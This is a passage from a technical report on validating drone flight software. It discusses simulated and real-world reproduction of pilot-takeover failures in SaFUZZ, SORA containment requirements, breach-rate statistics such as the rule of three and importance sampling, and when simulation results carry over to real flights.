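| Delay before the pilot's command | Runs in which the takeover failed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0 of 20 (0%) |

The cause was the drone's flight mode at the moment of the command. DroneResponse began each takeoff in Stabilized mode and then switched to Offboard. A request for Position mode worked reliably only after that switch, and all 13 failures in the middle range happened while the drone was still in Stabilized mode. The team had not known that the request depended on the current mode. It is unclear how this dependence fits with the takeoff fix from the HIFuzz study, which put the drone into Offboard mode before the motors started.

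The 65% figure gives a rough idea of how long the drone ignored the pilot. If the delays were spread evenly between 1 and 5 seconds and the change to Offboard always came at the same point in the takeoff, that point was about 1 + 0.65 × 4 = 3.6 seconds in. With only 20 runs, it could plausibly have been between 2.6 and 4.4 seconds.

A pilot who reacted within a second was therefore worse off than one who waited six seconds. A pilot may also urgently need control during those seconds, for instance if the drone tips over as it leaves the ground. A tester who tried only one takeover late in the climb would have concluded that it worked.

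### What the developers had missed

The failing runs fell into 11 types of failure, which the researchers reviewed with DroneResponse's lead software architect, who had worked on the system for eight years. Seven were faults in how the system handled mode changes, and one was a fault in PX4, which did not switch off the motors after a landing in Stabilized mode. The other three were false alarms caused by mistakes in the decision tree.

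SaFUZZ tested a copy of the software frozen in January 2024. The developers kept working on the main version for the next 18 months without seeing SaFUZZ's results, so the researchers could check what ordinary testing had found. The researchers read the 147 of that period's 889 code changes that mentioned a mode or state by name, checked the project's problem reports, and asked the architect. The developers had run thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights in that time, but had found and fixed only one of the eight genuine failures, in which the drone ignored a land command while hovering.

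This is good evidence that ordinary testing misses mode-change faults, though a keyword search could have overlooked a repair described in other words. Chambers and colleagues had already described a problem similar to at least one of these in the October 2023 version of the HIFuzz paper. Mission software gave up control, was later reactivated and carried out old movement commands, which made the drone fly jerkily. They had also outlined a solution. SaFUZZ found much the same behaviour in the January 2024 software, so the team needed a way to get known faults fixed as well as find new ones.

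### Six failures repeated on a real drone

The researchers then tried to reproduce the failures on a six-rotor drone running the same versions of DroneResponse and PX4 as in the simulator. One person watched the software's state on a screen and told the remote pilot when to act. The pilot watched the aircraft and operated the transmitter.

The researchers left two of the eight genuine failures out of the field tests. One depended on GPS noise, which they could not easily control outdoors, and the other required a landing in Stabilized mode, which could have caused a crash. The remaining six gave these results.

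| What the test involved | Simulated drone | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| A land command during a hover | Ignored it | Began to land, then flew on to the next waypoint |
| A switch to Position mode during takeoff | Ignored it | Ignored it and took off |
| Offboard mode activated during a landing | Switched back and forth between modes and flew jerkily | Switched back and forth and nearly crashed before the pilot saved it |
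| A return command during takeoff | Ignored it | Ignored it, and the pilot could not switch off the motors until after another manual takeoff |
| A switch to Position mode while returning after a geofence breach | Responded only after landing | Obeyed |
| A switch to Position mode after a breach that triggered only a warning | Ignored it | Obeyed immediately |

Chambers and colleagues count the first four as reproduced. The match is loose for the land command, since the real drone at least started to descend, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record such differences. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes measuring the gap between simulation and field by correlating simulated and real flight traces, which would show when the two began to diverge.

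In the last two tests, the drone appeared less obedient in simulation than it was in the field. The team suggests that the simulated geofence was not realistic enough, but that can't be the whole explanation, because PX4 itself checks the geofence and the same version ran in both settings. The differences must have come from PX4's inputs, such as the position readings, the timing or the commands. In the simulator, a program sent each command as a message after a precisely timed delay. In the field, one person spoke, another moved a switch, and the command travelled by radio, a sequence that probably took a second or more.

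Timing could matter because a pilot can override a PX4 failsafe by changing mode during the short hover before it, and the real drone allowed this. The team could test this explanation by measuring the delay in the field recordings and repeating the simulated tests with the same delay. If the simulated drone then obeyed, the geofence would not be the cause.

Geofences can be simulated well. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), a pilot flew a real drone at 104 km/h to test a virtual barrier, and the results agreed closely with the simulation. In another test, the drone dropped from 70 metres with no commands from the pilot, as if the radio had failed. The simulated drone fell 10 km/h faster than the real one because the model left out air resistance. These tests compared the drone's motion near a boundary, whereas the SaFUZZ tests also depended on how two layers of software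 and a pilot's command interacted after a breach.

Another difference was that the Notre Dame team's real geofences behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected. Other PX4 users have reported similar trouble. In the forum post *False Geofence Trigger*, a user whose geofence triggered while the drone was accelerating, apparently before it reached the fence, suspected a feature that predicts breaches from the drone's motion. *Geofence Altitude Premature Trigger and Overshoot Loop* describes a height limit that triggered 5 to 10 metres too low and then made the drone climb to the wrong altitude. Its writer worried that the remote pilot might panic. These individual reports may be unrelated to the Notre Dame results, but an early trigger can change a drone's flight mode when the pilot doesn't expect it.

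### How much the numbers show

A real drone reproduced four of the six simulated failures, or 67%, but six cases are too few to estimate the true share precisely. If the six were a random sample of such failures, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 22% to 96%. The team would need around 85 cases to estimate the share to within 10 percentage points.

The six cases were not a random sample either, since they all came from one system and the team left out two others for practical reasons. With those two included, the result would have been between four and six out of eight, depending on how many of them recurred.

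The evidence that geofences are the simulator's weak point is also thin. Three of the six cases came from geofence tests. Two of these were the mismatches, and the third, the failure in which the drone switched back and forth between modes, did recur. If the two mismatches had fallen at random among the six cases, there would have been a one-in-five chance that both came from geofence tests.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) calculates success rates only from simulated flights, which its test program repeated five times per mission for each AI model and autopilot. It reports real flights individually. This is sensible when each real flight needs a charged battery and a safety pilot and may damage the aircraft.

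SaFUZZ's 77 failures in 11,160 simulated tests give a rate of 0.7%, but this is not the chance that DroneResponse will ignore its pilot. The total includes the oracle's false alarms and failures that did not recur in the field. More importantly, the rate depends on which tests the team chose to run. Only 10 of the 3,600 tests of pilot commands failed, even though a takeover in the first second of takeoff failed every time in the follow-up runs. The published specification pairs takeoff with Offboard mode, in which the takeover works, so the main campaign probably sent few commands during the vulnerable seconds. A specification that concentrated on those seconds could have produced a failure rate close to 100% for the same software.

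In service, the rate would depend on when pilots take over. If they mostly take over because something has gone wrong just after takeoff, they could encounter this fault far more often than 0.7% of the time.

The field tests also checked only whether failures seen in simulation were real. The team did not repeat a sample of the tests that the software had passed in simulation. The takeoff fault that occurred one time in seven shows that software can pass in simulation and fail on a real drone, which is more dangerous than a false failure. The team would have learned more about this risk by repeating 20 randomly chosen passed tests outdoors, after a safety review, than by repeating the failures.

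### What a simulated operator leaves out

Tests with a simulated operator can't show whether a person would notice a problem, pick the right command or send it in time. Chambers and colleagues write that with only simulated operators, they had to "imagine" how a real user would see and respond to events.

Programmers can imitate some human weaknesses in a simulated pilot. They can represent hesitation by drawing each delay from the reaction times of real pilots, and slips by making the simulated pilot choose the neighbouring switch position in one command out of 50. Confusion is harder to imitate because a confused pilot acts on a wrong idea of what the drone is doing, and the programmer has to guess that idea.

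A larger gap in the testing is what people do after a command fails. SaFUZZ sent one command in each test and then monitored the drone. A pilot whose takeover is ignored half a second into takeoff may flip the switch again, push the throttle, shout to a colleague or reach for the kill switch, which had three different effects in the HIFuzz tests. Each reaction changes the flight, and the drone's response then affects what the pilot does next. A simulated operator could try such sequences, but their number grows quickly, and records of real emergencies would be the best guide to which ones matter.

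Putting people in the simulator only partly closes this gap. In HIFuzz, the app gave the pilot time to prepare for each action and then signaled when to perform it. The pilot was a trained member of the research team who knew that something might go wrong. The tests therefore checked how the drone responded to a person's inputs on a real transmitter, but not whether the pilot could detect a problem and decide what to do. Chambers and colleagues report that the testers found the instructions clear but the extra workload of following them challenging, and suggest adding a coach to support the pilot.

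Outdoors, the sun's glare can hide the drone or make a screen unreadable, and a mistake can injure someone or destroy an expensive aircraft. Fear might make a pilot take over too early, freeze, or keep manual control when letting the software land would be safer. The SaFUZZ field tests included these pressures, but there too a colleague told the pilot when to act. A better test would have the pilot supervise a routine flight without knowing whether or when a fault would occur. The team could reduce the risk with a simulated fault that a second pilot could cancel immediately.

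Researchers also need to check whether people react to a simulated drone as they would to a real one. *Validating Drone Trust Testing in Navigation Deviation Cases in Simulation* (Rezaei Khavas, Meriaux and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan, without results, to make this comparison for drones that stray from their path. Participants would watch videos of real and simulated flights, ranging from no deviation to a collision with a wall, and say how much they trusted the drone. Even if their answers for real and simulated flights matched closely, people might behave differently when flying the drone themselves.

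### Follow-up work

The main follow-up to HIFuzz is SaFUZZ, which Chambers and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026. A student project from the same research group improved the step that chooses which simulated tests people should repeat, which matters because human testers never see a failure that this step leaves out. Porter and Mimnaugh, who carried out the project, removed successful flights from the data and used a different grouping method to separate the kinds of failure more clearly.

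No outside group appears to have repeated either study. Chambers and colleagues described how HIFuzz could apply to a student-built robot, a self-driving car platform and a drone system that uses ArduPilot, but did not run those tests. The ArduPilot system would make a good first replication, though the test oracle would need new rules. ArduPilot blocks mode changes when a multirotor is outside its fence, so a drone that rejected a pilot's mode change there would be working as designed. The tester would have to decide whether to count that as a failure of the drone or of its design.

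## How much breach-free simulation supports a breach rate

Many commercial drone flights in Europe and the UK need an approval that depends partly on how often the drone might leave its operational volume. Operators usually apply for it through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. At the least demanding level of version 2.5, operators can choose to show that the drone will leave its volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. Showing this takes many hours of flying, and simulated hours are much cheaper than real ones.

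### What SORA 2.5 asks for

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out three levels of containment. All three require the flight to end immediately if the drone leaves its volume. They also require a ground risk buffer, a strip of land around the volume where a drone that has left it can come down.

| Level | Leaving the operational volume | Leaving the buffer | Evidence |
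|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No probable single failure causes it, or the chance is below 1 in 1,000 per flight hour | No separate requirement | The operator's declaration, with a design appraisal and tests of how the flight ends |
| Medium | Same as low | No single failure causes it, and software that could cause it follows a recognised standard | Supporting evidence, typically from tests, analysis, simulation, inspection and design review |
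| High | No remote single failure causes it, or the chance is below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour | Same as medium | Same as medium, but EASA verifies the design and a national authority or its delegate checks the rest |

Engineers expect a "probable" failure to happen at least once in an item's working life. A "remote" failure is unlikely in the life of any one drone but likely to happen several times across all drones of that type.

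The required containment level depends on the drone's size, the people nearby and the operation's SAIL, a grade from I to VI that rises with the reliability the operation must show. In JARUS's example, a 2.5-metre drone at SAIL III has a top speed of 30 m/s, so it could fly 5.4 kilometres in three minutes. Low containment is enough if the land within that distance averages 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre and no very large crowds are close by.

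An operator who chooses the "no single failure" option doesn't need to show a rate. At the low level, EASA accepts a simple written justification with diagrams of how the system works. But EASA's definition of a failure excludes errors, although errors may cause failures. The climb to 734 feet involved a geofence with no action set and a misplaced throttle stick. A review of component failures could miss both. A measured rate would include such flights, provided the people and settings in the test were realistic.

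The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) used the same limits in its 2025 version, CAA's *COR*, and required applicants to justify the simulated environment when they used simulation as evidence. A revision took effect on 1 October 2026. Operators can now declare that they meet the low level, and for the medium level they need only agree with the CAA on how they will show compliance, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*. sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026) reports that the limits for higher-risk operations are now one exit from the buffer per 10,000 or 1,000,000 flight hours, and leaving the buffer is rarer than leaving the volume.

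### The rule of three

Suppose a drone leaves its volume λ times per flight hour on average, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance of flying *n* hours without a breach is then *e*^(−λ*n*). A drone with a high rate could still get through a short campaign by luck, so the tester looks for the rate at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

*e*^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ*n* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/*n*.

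After *n* breach-free hours, the 95% upper limit on the breach rate is about 3/*n* per hour, a result called the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but a drone with a rate above that limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing those hours without a breach.

Supporting a breach rate of one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 breach-free hours, and supporting one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A real drone flying 30 hours a week would need about two years to fly 3,000 hours and 192 years to fly 300,000. In simulation, 100 copies each running at ten times real speed could complete the 300,000 hours in 12.5 days.

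EASA applies the same rule to flight tests that manufacturers use to demonstrate reliability. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, SORA assumes that an operation loses control less than once in 10 flight hours at SAIL I, once in 100 at SAIL II and once in 1,000 at SAIL III. EASA accordingly asks for at least 30, 300 and 3,000 hours without a failure. It considers the method unfeasible for SAIL IV and above. The UK guidance, CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology*, also lists 30,000 hours for SAIL IV. These hours support a rate of losing control. That rate is usually higher than the rate of leaving the volume, because some drones crash before leaving it.

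A drone that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. If the requirement is one breach in 1,000 hours and the drone's true rate is one in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a breach. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 58,000 hours. Manufacturers whose drones barely meet the requirement should therefore plan for a much longer campaign that allows some breaches.

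With one breach, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the campaign needs about 4,700 hours instead of 3,000 to support the same rate. The team has to choose the length in advance. If it plans for 3,000 hours and extends the campaign only after seeing a breach, the drone gets a second chance to pass, and a drone with a true rate of exactly one breach per 1,000 hours would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

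Fixing the cause of a breach changes the design that the earlier hours tested. The CAA's guidance requires an analysis of whether those hours still count, and the team may have to repeat the whole campaign.

### Which hours count

The rule of three assumes that the hours are independent and resemble the flying the drone will do in service. A simulator makes it easy to violate both assumptions. Nine thousand repetitions of one 20-minute flight add up to 3,000 hours, but if the wind, route and timing never change, the team has learned little more than it would from a single flight.

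A realistic mix of conditions is especially important for software, because a software fault usually causes trouble only when particular conditions coincide, and its rate in service depends on how often they do. Motor failures have a fairly natural rate per hour because motors wear out. The CAA warns that testing by operating time may not allow accurate analysis of software, and recommends methods such as model checking. The rule of three does not apply to a campaign that seeks out dangerous conditions, as SaFUZZ did, because its mix of conditions differs from the mix in service.

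Hours can also be the wrong unit. Suppose a team simulates 3,000 hours of half-hour survey flights without a breach, and a delivery company wants to use the result for six-minute flights. If breaches happen mainly during takeoff, the evidence is 6,000 takeoffs, which gives an upper limit of one breach in 2,000 takeoffs. The delivery drones take off ten times an hour, so their upper limit is one breach in 200 flight hours, five times the rate allowed for low containment.

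When a limit depends on a person's command, the natural unit to count is the command. To support the claim that at least 99% of overrides succeed, at 95% confidence, a team needs 299 valid overrides without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

### Reaching rare events with fewer runs

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making rare conditions common in the simulator and correcting for the change. Each run's weight is the chance of its conditions in service divided by their chance in the simulation. The estimated breach rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a breach, divided by the total number of runs.

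Suppose each simulated flight lasts an hour. In service, a strong gust occurs in one flight in 100 and a large position error in one in 1,000, independently of each other. A test team suspects that the two together can push the drone out of its volume, but doesn't know how often they do. Ordinary random sampling would produce the combination only once in 100,000 flights on average, so the team instead gives each event a 50% chance in each simulated flight.

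| Conditions in the flight | Chance in service | Chance in the simulation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 0.98901 | 0.25 | 3.956 |
| Strong gust only | 0.00999 | 0.25 | 0.03996 |
| Position error only | 0.00099 | 0.25 | 0.00396 |
| Both events | 0.00001 | 0.25 | 0.00004 |

The team runs 1,000 flights, and 100 of them end in a breach, all with both events. The estimated rate is

100 × 0.00004 / 1,000 = 0.000004,

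or one breach in 250,000 flight hours, with a statistical error of about 20% either way. Ordinary sampling would need about 25 million hours to produce 100 breaches.

The team needs fewer simulated flights only for the combination that it made more common. If just one of the breaches had happened in a flight with a gust and no position error, its weight would have added 0.00004 to the estimate, ten times as much as the other breaches together, and the result would have been about one in 23,000 hours. The roughly 250 flights with neither event had no breaches, but by the rule of three, this shows only that the breach rate in such flights is below about 1.2%. A team that wants to support a total rate of one in 100,000 still needs strong evidence about ordinary flights.

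The weights also depend on the assumed probabilities. Tall buildings can cause gusts and block satellite signals in the same place. If a tenth of position errors happened during strong gusts, the combination would be ten times as common as the team assumed, and the breach rate would be one in 25,000 hours. Flight records from the intended area could correct the assumed probabilities, but more simulation wouldn't.

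### Causes that the simulator leaves out

A simulator that omits a cause of breaches will give the wrong rate however long it runs. The real breach rate is approximately the sum of two parts:

λ(real) = λ(simulated causes) + λ(omitted causes).

Suppose the causes modeled in the simulator produce one breach per 100,000 hours, and the simulator omits a sensor fault that produces one per 2,000 hours. The real rate is 0.00001 + 0.0005 = 0.00051 breaches per hour, or about one per 1,960 hours. After 100 million simulated hours, the team would have seen about 1,000 breaches and would know the simulated rate to within about 6%. Its estimate would still be about one breach per 100,000 hours, and the real drone would leave its volume about 51 times as often as that estimate predicts.

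This drone would still meet the one-in-1,000 limit for low and medium containment but would fail the one-in-10,000 limit for high containment. Omissions matter more as the limit gets lower, because a rarer omitted cause is enough to exceed it.

In one extreme case, DroneResponse had a fault in one of every seven real takeoffs that never appeared in the simulator. If 10,000 simulated takeoffs had been fault-free, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of one fault in 3,333 takeoffs, about 1/480 of the real rate.

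Real flights would eventually expose the missing sensor fault, but a short field trial could easily miss it. If the fault causes an average of one breach every 2,000 flight hours, a 1,000-hour trial has a 39% chance of encountering it, and a 95% chance requires about 6,000 hours.

Suppose a team has 300,000 simulated hours and 3,000 real ones, all breach-free. The real hours alone support an upper limit of one breach per 1,000 hours. Adding the simulated hours would give a limit of about one per 100,000, but this treats a simulated hour as equal to a real one. The simulated hours can lower the limit only if the team has separate evidence, such as comparisons with real flights, that the simulator includes the relevant causes of breaches. EASA's containment rules require applicants to justify the simulated environment but don't set a numerical standard for doing so.

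### Do drones leave their volume less often than SORA assumes?

Some operators think SORA's rates are far too pessimistic. *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* (Franken, Metz and Zuidhof, 2025) argues that professional operators' drones leave their volume about 100 times less often than SORA assumes. DCRO, the Dutch association of certified drone operators, published this white paper in January 2025. It uses records from 37 DCRO members and four large foreign operators, together with statements from the drone manufacturer DJI.

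The paper covers two events: leaving the volume and a "flyaway". A drone leaves its volume if it crosses the boundary, even if the pilot then brings it back. DCRO counts a flyaway only if a loss of control made the drone leave and the flight ends outside the volume. For low containment, JARUS assumes that a drone leaves its volume once in 1,000 hours and that the means of ending the flight fails one time in ten, which gives one flyaway in 10,000 hours.

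| Event | JARUS's assumption | DCRO's conclusion | Main data behind DCRO's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the volume | 1 in 1,000 hours | About 1 in 100,000 | DJI's figures for six products, which average about 1 in 57,000 |
| Flyaway | 1 in 10,000 hours | About 1 in 1,000,000 | One flyaway in the operators' 1,411,183 hours |

Press reports confused these figures. Unmanned Airspace's *Dutch RPAS association finds flyaway risk is significantly less than previously accepted* attributes the one-in-100,000 figure to the operators' 1.4 million hours. But Franken and colleagues acknowledge that they have no statistics on how often operators' drones left the volume and came back. DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025) gives one flyaway in 714,000 hours, which repeats an arithmetic error in the paper. The paper gives the rate as 1.4 per million hours, but one flyaway in 1,411,183 hours is 0.7 per million.

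Franken and colleagues try to connect the two sets of data by estimating the flyaway rate as 10% of DJI's average rate for leaving the volume. This gives 1.75 flyaways per million hours, which they call very close to the operators' 1.4. With the error corrected, the operators' rate is 0.7, so the match is less close. A single flyaway is also compatible with a wide range of rates, and the 10% comes from JARUS's assumptions. The comparison therefore adds little support to DJI's figures.

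Those figures are the only direct evidence about drones leaving their volume, and they come from a company that benefits if regulators accept its products as they are. On average, they are 57 times lower than JARUS assumes, a factor the paper rounds up to 100. The paper's table gives the amount of flying behind only one of the figures, 5.4 million flight hours, which a later passage calls 5.4 million flights. It is also unclear how a manufacturer would know the approved volume for each flight, since operators define it in their own applications.

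The operators also have an interest in the result. At medium and high containment, they may have to add a flight termination system. Franken and colleagues say these systems are costly and more likely to malfunction than the drone is to leave its volume. The paper gives no failure rate for them, so readers can't check that comparison. Franken and colleagues accept that operators and manufacturers have a reason to report too few flyaways, but say nobody has better data.

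Under-reporting alone probably doesn't explain the low flyaway count. At JARUS's assumed rate, the operators would have had about 141 flyaways, so they would have had to leave 140 unreported. The hours are less certain, because DCRO's members recorded flights and the association assumed an average of 20 minutes each. If the true average were 10 minutes, the members' total hours would be halved, but the expected number of flyaways would still be far higher than the number reported. JARUS's assumed rate looks pessimistic for flyaways by trained operators.

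DCRO's members all lost control on "numerous occasions" between 2011 and 2023, and Franken and colleagues credit the pilots' training for the absence of flyaways in that period. A low rate achieved by trained pilots may not apply to one supervisor with 15 drones and no control stick.

DCRO asks regulators to make safety data reporting compulsory and, for professional operators, to stop considering the risk to people beyond the buffer. The paper's gaps are a good reason to make reporting compulsory, but they also make it too early to stop considering that risk, especially for flights near large crowds.

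No regulator appears to have published a direct reply. EASA kept the one-in-1,000 limit in the rules it adopted in September 2025, eight months after the paper. JARUS acknowledges that its standard method may sometimes overestimate the risk beyond the buffer, and lets operators use a more detailed calculation instead. Proving a lower rate for leaving the volume would still not exempt European operators from the extra requirements at medium and high containment. DJI's average already meets the one-in-10,000 limit, but at those levels EASA also requires that no single failure take the drone out of the buffer, and it offers no numerical alternative to that rule.

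The operators may already have the data to test the claim about how often drones leave their volume. Over the 1.4 million hours, drones would have left their volume about 1,400 times at JARUS's assumed rate, or about 25 times at DJI's average rate. Where the flight logs and records of the approved volumes still exist, a program could compare them and count every exit, including those that ended with a safe landing at home.

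## When a simulation result carries over to real flights

A team can simulate enough flights to support a very low breach rate, but that rate describes the simulated drone. Suppose the team simulates 10,000 overrides at different points in a mission, and the drone obeys within two seconds every time. To conclude that a pilot can regain control of the real drone within two seconds, the team needs five premises:

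1. The formula that judges the flights captures the limit people intended.
2. The simulated scenarios cover the conditions of the real flights.
3. The simulator is accurate for the quantities that decide this claim.
4. The simulated operator, or the people recruited for the test, act as a real pilot would.
5. The software, settings and aircraft in service are the ones the team tested.

### The formula and the scenarios

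A drone can enter Position mode on time and still leave the pilot without control. A formula for pilot control only has to fail the flights that experienced people would call failures, even though someone can always think of another case like this one. The team can check the formula by asking pilots to label a sample of recorded flights, some with planted faults, without seeing the formula's results. If the pilots call a flight a failure and the formula passed it, the formula needs another condition. If the pilots disagree with each other, as the HIFuzz reviewers did over 12 of their 29 flights, the team first has to decide what it meant by control.

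The scenarios are harder to defend, because real conditions vary in more ways than anyone can list and small differences can change the outcome. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, ran about 5,000 simulated flights with PX4's obstacle-avoidance software. Four of their tests differed only slightly in the position of one obstacle. In one, the drone flew smoothly past the obstacle at a safe distance, and in another it hesitated and crashed.

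A team can restrict the drone to conditions like those it tested. If the simulated wind never exceeded 10 m/s, the operator can forbid flights in stronger wind. This works only for conditions that somebody can recognise in time, such as wind, and not for an unusual order of messages inside the autopilot.

The best way to check whether the simulated scenarios cover real use is to compare them with logs from service. If 4% of real overrides happen in combinations of flight mode and mission state that the team never simulated, even a perfect simulation record can't support the claim that 99% of overrides succeed, because all of that 4% might fail.

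### The simulator and the operator

*Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 47 drone experts, lists turbulence, motor delays, sensor noise and satellite signals that bounce off surfaces among the reasons why software trained in simulation fails on real drones. It adds that more detailed simulation isn't enough, because researchers also need to understand which differences between simulation and reality matter for safety and which only affect performance.

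For a single claim, a team can often answer that question with measurements. The two-second claim depends on a response time. Suppose paired tests, with the same override in the simulator and in flight, show that the two response times never differ by more than ε seconds. A simulated time *t* then supports the claim if

*t* + ε ≤ 2.

If the simulator's error ε is 0.4 seconds, a simulated response of 1.2 seconds leaves enough margin, but one of 1.8 seconds does not. The robustness value, which measures this margin, must be at least ε in simulation.

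This reasoning applies only to gradual errors. If a small timing difference triggers a race condition, the drone may not respond to the pilot at all, and no fixed ε covers that. The team should therefore concentrate its paired flights around mode changes, where such abrupt failures are most likely.

Simulated operators also leave out much of what real pilots do under stress. Researchers have models of human behaviour, belief and intention, but combining them into something developers can use is an unsolved problem, according to Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues in *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024). Butler and colleagues warn that when a person takes back control in an emergency, there can be a dangerous period when neither the person nor the software has a full picture of the situation.

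The two-second claim avoids part of this difficulty because it measures time from when the pilot moves the switch. The simulated operator only has to reproduce which commands pilots send and when, not how they notice trouble. A team can record the transmitter's output while pilots deal with unannounced faults in training, then replay the recordings in the simulator. The recorded commands can't change in response to what the simulated drone does, so they are most useful for the first second or two. They would be poor evidence for a broader claim that pilots stop a drone in time.

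### The drone in service

A drone rarely stays as it was on the day of the test, because operators change settings, developers release updates, and airframes and motors wear. Most of these changes probably have nothing to do with overrides, but the climb to 734 feet depended partly on one fence setting, and PX4 version 1.18 changed how a pilot takes over with the sticks.

A better approach is to have ground software compare the drone's software versions and complete list of settings with those in the test records, and block takeoff if they differ. This comparison can't detect wear, such as a slow motor, so the drone also needs inspections and occasional repeat flights.

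### What each kind of result supports

Conclusions drawn from a breach in simulation depend less on the five premises than conclusions drawn from a clean record. One realistic scenario is enough to show that the flight software can break the limit, so the scenarios don't have to cover all real conditions. The team should still repeat the run because, as Khatiri and colleagues point out, randomness in the simulator, the sensors and the planning software can change the outcome. A breach in, say, 3 of 20 runs is a good reason to investigate the code or restrict flights, but it doesn't establish how often, or even whether, the real drone will do the same.

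Four of the six simulated failures that the Notre Dame team tried to reproduce on a real drone did recur. Le Goues and colleagues say that faults found in simulation are unlikely to occur in the field, which is too pessimistic as a general rule.

A simulation campaign that finds no breach supports an upper limit on the breach rate for the causes and conditions in the simulator. Treating that result as proof of safety would be arguing from ignorance, as Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) call it in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. Their example is the belief that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. A campaign with no breaches is more informative if the team first planted known faults and the search found most of them, for example 18 of 20, though this only shows that the search is good at finding faults of those kinds.

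If a breach seen in simulation recurs in a valid real flight, that flight alone disproves any claim that the drone always obeys. It doesn't show how often the breach happens. It supports the simulator only if both traces show the same sequence of events, since the simulated and real drones can ignore a land command for different reasons. If the sequences match, the team can develop a repair in the simulator and use real flights to confirm it.

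If a breach seen in simulation does not recur in a few real flights, the real drone may still have the fault. Suppose the simulated drone fails to respond to the pilot in 10% of runs. A real drone with the same fault would have a 35% chance of completing ten flights without a failure. The team would need 29 flights without a failure to rule out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence, and each flight would have to reproduce the conditions that trigger the fault.

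Those flights would still not explain the simulated breach. To show that the simulator caused it, the team has to find how the simulation differs from the real flights, such as a delay that the simulator leaves out, and correct the simulator. If the simulated breach then disappears, the explanation is probably right. The team should also rerun the tests that the drone passed, because the same error may have been hiding breaches.

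### Running one requirement at four levels

Teams can look for such differences systematically by testing the same requirement at increasing levels of realism. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* describes this method with four levels. Level 0 tests individual components, level 1 uses a full simulation, level 2 connects physical parts such as the flight controller to the simulator, and level 3 is real flight.

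The team writes the requirement once, with the properties to check and the conditions under which they must hold. For each level of testing, it then turns the requirement into a concrete test, called a "test story". In simulation, the test story contains the wind and surroundings, the mission, the connection to the flight software, and monitoring programs that record whether the properties held. Outdoors, it is a set of instructions and checklists for the field crew.

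In one of the paper's examples, a drone must fly through several waypoints in gusts of up to 23 miles per hour while deviating less than 5% from its path. The drone first flies the mission in AirSim, a simulator built on a game engine. PX4 then runs on a physical flight controller connected to AirSim, with the same story and monitoring programs. Finally, the team flies the mission at a site with suitable wind and also logs temperatures, supply voltage, GPS strength and radio reception. A test moves up only after it has passed at the level below, so a dangerous fault is more likely to appear where it can't hurt anyone.

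Comparing levels can show where a gap comes from. Suppose an override takes 0.4 seconds in pure simulation, 0.6 seconds with the physical flight controller and 1.1 seconds outdoors. The flight controller probably accounts for the first increase, and the radio or the motors for the second. Improving the simulated radio link or motors would therefore probably narrow the gap more than improving the simulated processor.

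The published results are preliminary. The researchers expressed two requirements for their own drone system in this form, the wind requirement and one about avoiding obstacles, and judged the method suitable for both simulation and field testing. Their work offers a way to measure the gap between simulated and real flights, but they didn't publish a pair of matching traces that would show its size.

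Their wind example also shows how hard it is to match conditions. "Gusts of up to 23 miles per hour" would also cover a calm day, so a field test needs a minimum wind as well as a maximum. The researchers note that widely used simulators apply either a uniform wind or turbulence from a statistical model that ignores the shape of the surroundings. Yet they connect the test to a safety claim about avoiding buildings in gusty wind, where that shape matters most. They could make a fairer comparison by measuring the wind during the real flight and entering it in the simulator afterwards.

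Coupled testing repeats outdoors the tests that a drone passed in simulation, whereas the SaFUZZ team repeated outdoors the tests that failed. A team that has the resources should repeat both kinds.

### Why faults in mode changes may carry over better

When a pilot moves a mode switch, the autopilot's response depends mostly on the current mode, the requested mode, and whether conditions such as a position fix are met. Software-in-the-loop simulation can reproduce these discrete inputs exactly and runs the same code that handles them in flight. It can only approximate wind, radio reception, satellite signals and camera images. A logic fault in a mode change should therefore be more likely to recur on a real drone than a failure that depends on a gust.

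The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. It fits the four failures that recurred on the Notre Dame drone, which all involved a command or mode change that conflicted with what the drone was doing. But the two failures that didn't recur also involved mode switches, and the same team's software had a takeoff fault that appeared only on real drones. Timing could explain these exceptions. If so, the hypothesis may hold only for faults that don't depend on the order in which messages arrive.

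A direct test would be expensive but simple. The team would randomly pick 40 simulated logic failures and 40 simulated failures caused by wind or sensors, then try to reproduce each one outdoors. If 80% of the logic failures and 50% of the others recurred, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

Simulated physical conditions can make a drone look safer or less safe than it would be in a real flight. A uniform wind is easier to fly in than gusts around a building, so a simulated drone may stay inside a boundary that a real one would cross. Simulated camera images can have the opposite effect if they look unlike anything in the vision model's training data and cause errors that real images would not. For radio, Gohar and colleagues give the example of someone who concludes that a drone will receive a signal in the air because it receives one on the ground. Someone could make the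 same mistake after testing in a simulator that delivers every message.

### Learned navigation

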